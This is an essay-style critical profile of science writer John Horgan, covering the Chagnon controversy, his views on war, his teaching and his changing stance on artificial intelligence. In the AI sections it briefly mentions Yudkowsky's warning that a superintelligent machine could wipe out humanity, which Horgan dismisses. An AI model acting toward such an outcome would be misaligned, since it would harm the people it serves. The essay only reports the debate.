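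In *Darkness in El Dorado* (2000), the journalist Patrick Tierney accused Chagnon of stirring up the violence he described, for example by rewarding displays of aggression with machetes. His gravest charge was that Chagnon and the geneticist James Neel had caused or worsened a deadly measles epidemic in 1968 by using a dangerous vaccine. Horgan (2000) reviewed the book for *The New York Times* and wrote that Tierney had convinced him that Chagnon's critics were right. He thought that Tierney "should have worked harder to prove" the measles charge but that the book's "vivid, damning detail" outweighed its faults. He guessed that it would become a classic.

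Five prominent defenders of evolutionary explanations of behaviour, including Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett, Steven Pinker and Edward O. Wilson, wrote to the newspaper in protest. They said several institutions had already examined the accusations and refuted them (Dawkins et al., 2000). Horgan replied that their evidence came from "partisan attacks".

The five were right about measles. A task force of the American Anthropological Association found the allegation against Neel baseless, and the association (2002) announced that the vaccinations had "unquestionably" saved many lives. Its board wrote in a preface to the task force's report that Tierney had made "numerous unfounded, misrepresented, and sensationalistic accusations". Horgan had treated the false charge against Neel as one that needed more proof.

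But the task force did fault Chagnon's ethics on one point. After Venezuela refused him a research permit in 1990, he got access to military aircraft through wealthy associates of the country's president and flew repeatedly into Yanomami territory without quarantine precautions. Horgan had opened his review with such a flight, in which a helicopter blew the roofs off huts. The task force also judged the "fierce people" image false and damaging, but noted that Chagnon had modified it in later editions.

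In 2005 the association's members voted by 846 to 338 to rescind their acceptance of the report. The grounds given in the referendum were that the task force had ignored due process and broken the association's own ban on judging ethics cases. The text expressly excluded the merits of the charges, so the association withdrew its verdict without clearing Chagnon, although people sometimes describe the vote as clearing him. Other bodies, including the National Academy of Sciences, had rejected the charges they examined. Chagnon had already retired before the scandal, as Horgan's review mentions, although some accounts say it drove him into early retirement.

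Horgan's prediction came partly true. In *Yanomami*, by Borofsky, Albert and colleagues, anthropologists who disagreed sharply about Tierney said jointly that his book contained "clear errors" but had forced their profession to face ethical questions it had avoided.

When Chagnon died in 2019, Horgan wrote in *My Regrets about Controversial Anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon (RIP)* that he still stood by the review. His one major regret was not explaining how subtle Chagnon's views were. Chagnon had told him that there was no "warfare gene", that compulsively violent men often died before they could have children, and that Yanomami men fought because their culture admired it.

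He might have regretted more how he responded to pressure from the same five scholars. While he was still writing the review, they had emailed him to warn that praising the book might ruin his career. This disturbed him so much that he made the review more positive, because he wanted the book to get a hearing. Horgan is the only source for the emails, which he reconstructed from memory in *The Weird Irony at the Heart of the Napoleon Chagnon Affair*. If his account is accurate, the scholars behaved badly, but he still let their pressure affect his judgment.

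### *The End of War*

In 2008 Horgan asked Chagnon for an interview about whether war is inevitable. Chagnon refused and suggested that Horgan read the biologist Robert Trivers on deception and self-deception. In *The End of War* (2012), Horgan argued that war is a cultural invention, as the anthropologist Margaret Mead had proposed in 1940, and that people can give it up.

Horgan argued against what he calls the deep-roots theory, which holds that lethal group violence is in our genes and goes back to an ancestor we shared with chimpanzees. In a speech quoted in *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), he said it is the biological theory that "really drives me nuts", and he named Pinker, Wilson and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham among its promoters. Horgan drew on interviews and research in archaeology, anthropology and primatology. The oldest clear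 evidence of group killing, from a cemetery in the Nile valley, is only about 13,000 years old. Jane Goodall and her colleagues had watched chimpanzees in Tanzania for more than a decade before they recorded a lethal raid in 1974. In later columns he added studies of foragers, prehistoric skeletons and early settlements.

The archaeological argument is weaker than it sounds, because nomads left few graves and a spear wound may leave no mark on bone. The age of war also matters less than either side tends to assume. War need not be permanent even if its roots are ancient. Pinker had argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined enormously even though violent impulses are part of human nature. A recent invention can also be very hard to abandon. The best evidence for Horgan's conclusion is that countries such as Germany and Japan went from conquest to peace within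 a generation, too quickly for their people's genes to have changed.

Horgan also worried that people who think war is innate will not try to end it. Philip Anderson had made the same complaint about Horganism, and the argument is weak in both cases.

### Free books

Free Press, Houghton Mifflin and McSweeney's had published these books. Horgan put *Mind-Body Problems* (2018) on his website for free and sold paperback and electronic editions through Amazon. He could afford to do this because he has a salary from Stevens and writes "primarily for fun, not money". A small publisher, Terra Nova Press, released *Pay Attention* (2020), but *My Quantum Experiment* (2023) is also free online.

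In *Mind-Body Problems* he profiled nine thinkers, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, and Trivers, whom Chagnon had told him to read. Horgan argued that their lives had shaped their theories of the mind and that there will never be one correct theory of what we are. The profiles support the first claim much better than the second, because although a scientist's life may explain why a theory appealed to her, other people can still test whether it is right.

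*Pay Attention* is a lightly fictionalized memoir that follows a science writer's thoughts through a single day. Horgan tries to show what a mind is like from the inside, which brain scanners cannot do, but readers cannot tell which thoughts he had and which he made up.

*My Quantum Experiment* describes the studies that made Horgan doubt his own thesis. A beginner's confusion is weak evidence about a theory, so the book's argument depends on the disagreement among experts.

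### Teaching

Horgan is a teaching assistant professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, where he teaches three courses a semester. His courses have included first-year writing, a seminar in science writing, and War and Science. He also served on a committee that designed an undergraduate course on quantum technology.

Horgan directs the Center for Science Writings, where he arranges two or three talks a semester by authors of books on science and technology. Speakers have included the neurologist Oliver Sacks, the philosopher Peter Singer and the geographer Jared Diamond. Pinker and Wilson have also spoken there, although they signed the letter against his review.

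In autumn 2026 Horgan was teaching two sections of a required humanities course meant to help first-year students read and write at college level. Professors can choose their own theme, and his was the limits of knowledge. The first limit on his list is solipsism, since he cannot be sure that his students are conscious and they cannot be sure that he or ChatGPT is. Another is "self-gaslighting", his term for telling yourself a lie and believing it, which he says powerful people do most. He also tells students that they belong to a species of "arrogant apes" that did not evolve to solve the mysteries of existence.

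Horgan now teaches the end-of-science question in a different form. Most of the limits on knowledge he teaches come from the failings of the people seeking it, not from science's past success. The exception is what he calls "the weirdness". He tells students that even if governments spent their military budgets on pure science, the world would remain baffling, and would become more so the more we learned.

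One item on the list concerns a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes in a video often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Horgan asks his students what gorilla they might be missing now. The question also applies to his own argument in *The End of Science*, and the critics who drew on Thomas Kuhn had asked him much the same thing about the book.

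## The Cross-Check column and his views on artificial intelligence

Horgan's main outlet since 2010 has been Cross-Check, which began as a blog on *Scientific American*'s website. When the magazine closed its blogs in 2020, it kept him on as a guest columnist. By his own count, he wrote more than 500 online columns for it between 2010 and 2023. In January 2023 he revived the Cross-Check name on his own website, where he published about 200 more columns, without pay, over about the next three years.

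Horgan says the new Cross-Check is free in two senses, because readers pay nothing and he can write what he likes. *Scientific American* had given him "almost complete freedom" but had put his posts behind a paywall, and he now reposts updated versions of them. The name comes from ice hockey, where a cross-check is an illegal hit with the stick. Horgan says he has made a living "whacking experts" though he has no expertise himself, and that this sometimes seems contradictory even to him.

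In May 2016 Horgan spoke at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism, a New York meeting for people who debunk pseudoscience. He told the audience that they spent too much effort on "soft targets" such as homeopathy and Bigfoot, which hardly anyone in the room believed in, and too little on doubtful claims by respected scientists and doctors. His harder targets included string theory, routine mammograms, psychiatric drugs, the deep-roots theory of war, and the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses or merges with human intelligence and transforms human life.

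Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist and a leading figure in the movement, replied on his blog that Horgan did not know the people he was criticizing. He argued that sceptics concentrate on pseudoscience because most academics ignore it and because it does harm. Novella had the stronger argument on medicine, since David Gorski, a breast-cancer surgeon who writes for Novella's site *Science-Based Medicine*, had been discussing the overdiagnosis caused by mammograms for years. Horgan was more convincing about the habits of groups, because people who agree with one another about Bigfoot get little practice at doubt. Horgan reposted the speech in 2023 as *My Controversial Diatribe Against "Skeptics"*.

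He has been gentler with the magazine that fired him in 1997. When its editor, Laura Helmuth, resigned in November 2024 after insulting Trump voters online, Horgan praised her as a bold leader, and Jerry Coyne criticized him for defending the magazine's politics.

In July 2026 Horgan reported that Springer Nature had sold *Scientific American* on June 23 to LabX Media Group, a Canadian company that also owns *Discover* and *The Scientist*, and that LabX had promptly laid off 15 people. Horgan interviewed one of them, the senior editor Dan Vergano, who said that managers had interfered with the magazine's journalism before the sale and that the staff had formed a union in response. In May 2025 a column by Vergano had run under a headline about the United States heading toward dictatorship. Soon afterwards management ended opinion columns by staff.

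Some online commenters thought Springer Nature had sold the magazine because of the union. Vergano could confirm the union and the interference, but he was not in a position to know the owner's motive, and Horgan points out that the magazine had struggled to make a profit. Vergano also feared that LabX would fill the magazine with sponsored content, though he later told Horgan that the magazine was still covering science policy. He was more pessimistic about publishers that sell their articles to AI companies, saying, "You're essentially training the AI to do your job."

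### The Singularity

Horgan's first job was at *IEEE Spectrum*, which produced a special issue in 1984 on how artificial intelligence would change the world. He edited an article for it by the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth, who expected AI to be doing the work of lawyers, doctors and financial experts soon. Horgan believed the prediction. "And who was I to doubt authorities like Marvin Minsky?" he later wrote. Instead, funding dried up in one of the slumps that researchers call AI winters. Horgan told the story in a 2020 column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, which Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021) quotes at length.

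By 2008 Horgan was thoroughly skeptical of the Singularity. That year he contributed an essay called "The Consciousness Conundrum" to a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* on the subject. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known proponent of the Singularity, expected people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Horgan argued that even with a computer as powerful as a brain, nobody could do this without first solving the neural code, the set of rules by which electrical pulses in brain cells become perceptions, memories and decisions. Neuroscientists had not settled how much of the information lies in how often a cell fires and how much in the exact timing of its pulses. The code might also vary from person to person, because experience shapes each brain differently.

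The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted Horgan's view that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He wanted engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change rather than indulge in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

The argument is strong against uploading, and eighteen years later nobody has copied a human mind or knows how to. It is much weaker against the other half of the Singularity, the prediction that machines will become more intelligent than people, because a machine does not have to use the brain's code. The perceptron, a learning device of the 1950s, shows why. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

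w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The perceptron outputs yes if the total passes a threshold and no otherwise. After each wrong answer, a simple rule shifts the weights so that the same input is more likely to get the right answer next time. Today's language models also learn from examples, though they have many layers and billions of weights, and their makers use calculus to work out the adjustments. The makers borrowed the idea of a network from neuroscience but never needed to decipher what real neurons do.

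In 2008 Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is known for warning that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation "didn't go well" because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on immortality or on copying a brain, so an argument against Kurzweil does not necessarily refute it.

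Kurzweil remained Horgan's main target. The two debated at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which Horgan called "a revival meeting for the faithful". In 2010 Horgan wrote a blog post, *Singularity Schtick*, in response to a long, friendly article about Kurzweil in *The New York Times*. The article listed admirers of Kurzweil, including Bill Gates and the founders of Google. Horgan replied that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

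Horgan objected mainly to Kurzweil's claim that the brain is far simpler than it looks. Kurzweil reasoned that the brain's design is contained in the genome, which compresses to only about 50 million bytes, an amount engineers can handle. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, few of the promised medical benefits had appeared, and new drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease kept failing.

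Kurzweil's inference is bad, but Horgan's reply only partly addresses it. Slow progress in medicine is evidence against imminent immortality but has little bearing on computers. A more direct answer is that a short description can produce something very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have studied the game for more than two thousand years without exhausting it. A genome also builds a brain only inside a living cell, and the brain then needs years of experience. The post ends badly, with Horgan wondering whether Kurzweil believed his own claims or was just selling books and health supplements, even though he had found Kurzweil "all too sincere" when they debated.

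The *Times* had quoted a sceptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who thought the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Although Horgan, as the author of *The End of Science*, might have welcomed an ally, he wrote that Huebner sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil".

In the 2020 column Horgan called himself an AI doubter and drew on Erik Larson, whose book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* he endorsed. Larson argued that human and machine intelligence are radically different and that nobody knew how to close the gap. As an example of hype, Horgan cited Google Health's report in *Nature* that its program diagnosed breast cancer better than professionals. A group led by Benjamin Haibe-Kains objected that the company had not released enough of its methods and code for others to check the result. This was a fair complaint about how companies publish, but a result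 that outsiders cannot check may still be correct.

Mind Matters also mentions an older obstacle in AI research, that a program for one task, such as chess, could not easily be adapted to another. That obstacle has largely gone. A single model can now discuss a contract, write software and prove theorems, and Hayes-Roth's forecast looks much less foolish than it did when Horgan used it as a cautionary tale. Horgan has not been proved wrong outright, because he set no date and did not say that general-purpose AI was impossible. But he treated the failures of the 1980s as a guide to what would come next, and they were a poor guide. His other conclusion in the column, that our minds "remain as mysterious as ever", has lasted better, because advances in AI have not explained human minds.

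### From hype to alarm

Horgan started his free journal a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he has written about AI there ever since, in pieces such as *How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters* (2023), *The Singularity Cult* (2025) and *I Hate AI!* (2026). In *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI* (2026), he called AI the biggest science story of his career, bigger than the Bomb or climate change because nobody can ignore it.

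Horgan's complaint about AI has changed almost completely. Until 2020 he objected that it did not work as advertised. In *AI Ain't Gonna Save Higher Ed* (June 2026), he granted that it does some things "very well, better than humans", and said this was why he thought it catastrophic for science, mathematics and the institutions that sustain them.

Horgan refuses to talk to chatbots. Friends compare him to the men who would not look through Galileo's telescope. He prefers to compare himself to a reporter who covers the opioid crisis without trying opioids, because he thinks companies design chatbots to be addictive. His comparison fits the harms of AI, which a reporter can study in other people, better than it fits what AI can do. To judge that without trying the tools, he must rely on people who use them, and he distrusts many of those users.

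As a compromise, he decided to learn the mathematics of AI. With advice from two classmates from his quantum mechanics course, he began reading *Why Machines Learn* by Anil Ananthaswamy, which covers machine learning from the perceptron to the models behind ChatGPT. He admitted that he had started with a Google search, which returned an AI summary he had not asked for.

The book impressed him more than he wanted it to. In *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, Horgan (2026) compared the experience with a visit to the Nevada Test Site in December 1985, the day before scientists set off a nuclear device in a tunnel. He went because he hated nuclear weapons, but he became fascinated by how instruments could record data in the split second before the blast destroyed them, and he wrote a technically detailed 12-page report for *IEEE Spectrum*. He similarly admired the ingenuity of machine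 learning's inventors. But he doubted that knowing the mathematics would make him a better opponent of the industry, just as nobody needs a physics degree to know that hydrogen bombs are bad for children.

### Conscious and superintelligent machines

Horgan also did not expect the mathematics to show whether a machine is conscious. He considers that debate "irresolvable" because of solipsism, the first limit on knowledge that he teaches his students.

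Horgan is right that certainty is out of reach, but his argument proves less than he wants, because some answers can still be better supported than others. People attribute consciousness to one another, and to many animals, on the evidence of similar brains, bodies and behaviour, without being certain. Chatbots are an unusually hard case because they have no body or nervous system like ours, and because they learned from human writing, they can be expected to talk about feelings whether or not they have any. A theory of consciousness supported by studies of people and animals could still change how likely it seems that chatbots are conscious.

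Horgan dismissed the idea of superintelligent robots destroying humanity as "sci-fi bullshit" in the July column, but gave no argument. His arguments from 2008 and 2010 do not support this dismissal, because they concern copying brains and living forever. Yet in February he had imagined the inner life of a superintelligent machine. *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (Horgan, 2026) started from *Excession*, a 1996 novel by Iain Banks in which superintelligent spaceships spend their time exploring imaginary universes through a mathematics of their own. The physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch have also argued that an advanced intelligence would never run out of things to discover.

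Horgan repeated his prediction from the last chapter of *The End of Science* that the machine would eventually ask why anything exists, fail to answer and "go bonkers". He added that he could be wrong because he had been tripping at the time. Banks's spaceships suggest a better reason to doubt the prediction. A mind with endless mathematics to explore could leave that question unanswered and still be happy.

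### The conduct of the industry

Horgan fears what people will do with AI. He thinks the rich and powerful will use it to become more so, regardless of the harm to everyone else. He calls the companies "AI pushers" and accuses them of making their products addictive, rewarding obedient politicians and crushing defiant ones, building data centres that warm the climate, and selling systems that monitor and kill people. Each charge needs its own evidence, but the columns mostly list the charges without supporting them. For example, a company's interest in keeping people on its products does not by itself show that chatbots resemble heroin.

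Horgan is more specific about how the industry recruits experts. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia, wrote in *Boston Review* that a firm called Handshake AI had offered him between $185 and $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. Harris called this "alienated labor", Karl Marx's term for work that degrades the worker. Horgan sees experts taking money to build their own replacements, and the offer to Harris is good evidence for this. He also suspects that the companies expect these experts to serve as "shills", but this is a guess about motives, and it gives him a reason to discount almost any expert who speaks well of AI.

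He applied the same suspicion to a study that challenged his views. A student he calls Ian, too embarrassed to ask questions in his mathematics classes, had turned to ChatGPT and earned top marks. Ian cited a 2025 experiment in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Horgan noticed that the researchers had used ChatGPT to tidy their grammar and wondered whether he could trust them to judge it fairly. This is a weak reason to doubt a controlled experiment. A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers designed their tutor for the course, so the result may not apply to a student using an ordinary chatbot alone.

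Horgan guessed that AI is "more likely to destroy than improve STEM education". It is too early to tell whether he is right, but he could have cited better evidence. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without AI. Those who used a standard chatbot did 48 percent better in practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it, than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed the harm. The effect on learning therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether students still have to do the work themselves, which schools and companies can still choose.

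Stevens has created an AI major and a new school focused on AI. Horgan thinks students who prefer AI tutors may give universities a reason to replace professors. He also worries about researchers, and cited a report in *Science* in which senior astrophysicists feared that younger colleagues who rely on AI would never develop their own skills in mathematics and coding. In July he wrote that AI threatens the kind of intense inquiry that produced it. This is his most persuasive argument, because it doesn't depend on AI failing or companies acting badly. Pure science is an attempt to understand the universe, which requires people who can understand it.

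His most precise prediction concerns the quality of research. Horgan allowed that AI might help "a few good scientists", but argued that it also helps fools and frauds to produce nonsense faster. If signals grow linearly and noise grows exponentially, he wrote in June 2026, signals must eventually become undetectable, and "if we haven't reached that point yet, we will soon." The mathematics is correct. With signal a + bt and noise ceᵏᵗ, where t is time and the constants are positive, the ratio of signal to noise shrinks towards zero:

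(a + bt) / ceᵏᵗ → 0

But he measured neither quantity, and there is no obvious reason why AI should speed up bad work exponentially and good work only linearly. Finding the good work also depends on how it is checked. Five months after he wrote this, the communities that maintain the proof language Lean certified Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer, before anyone fully understood it. Mathematicians can therefore pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones, provided that somebody writes it in a form a machine can check. Biologists and psychologists have no such program and must still repeat the experiment.
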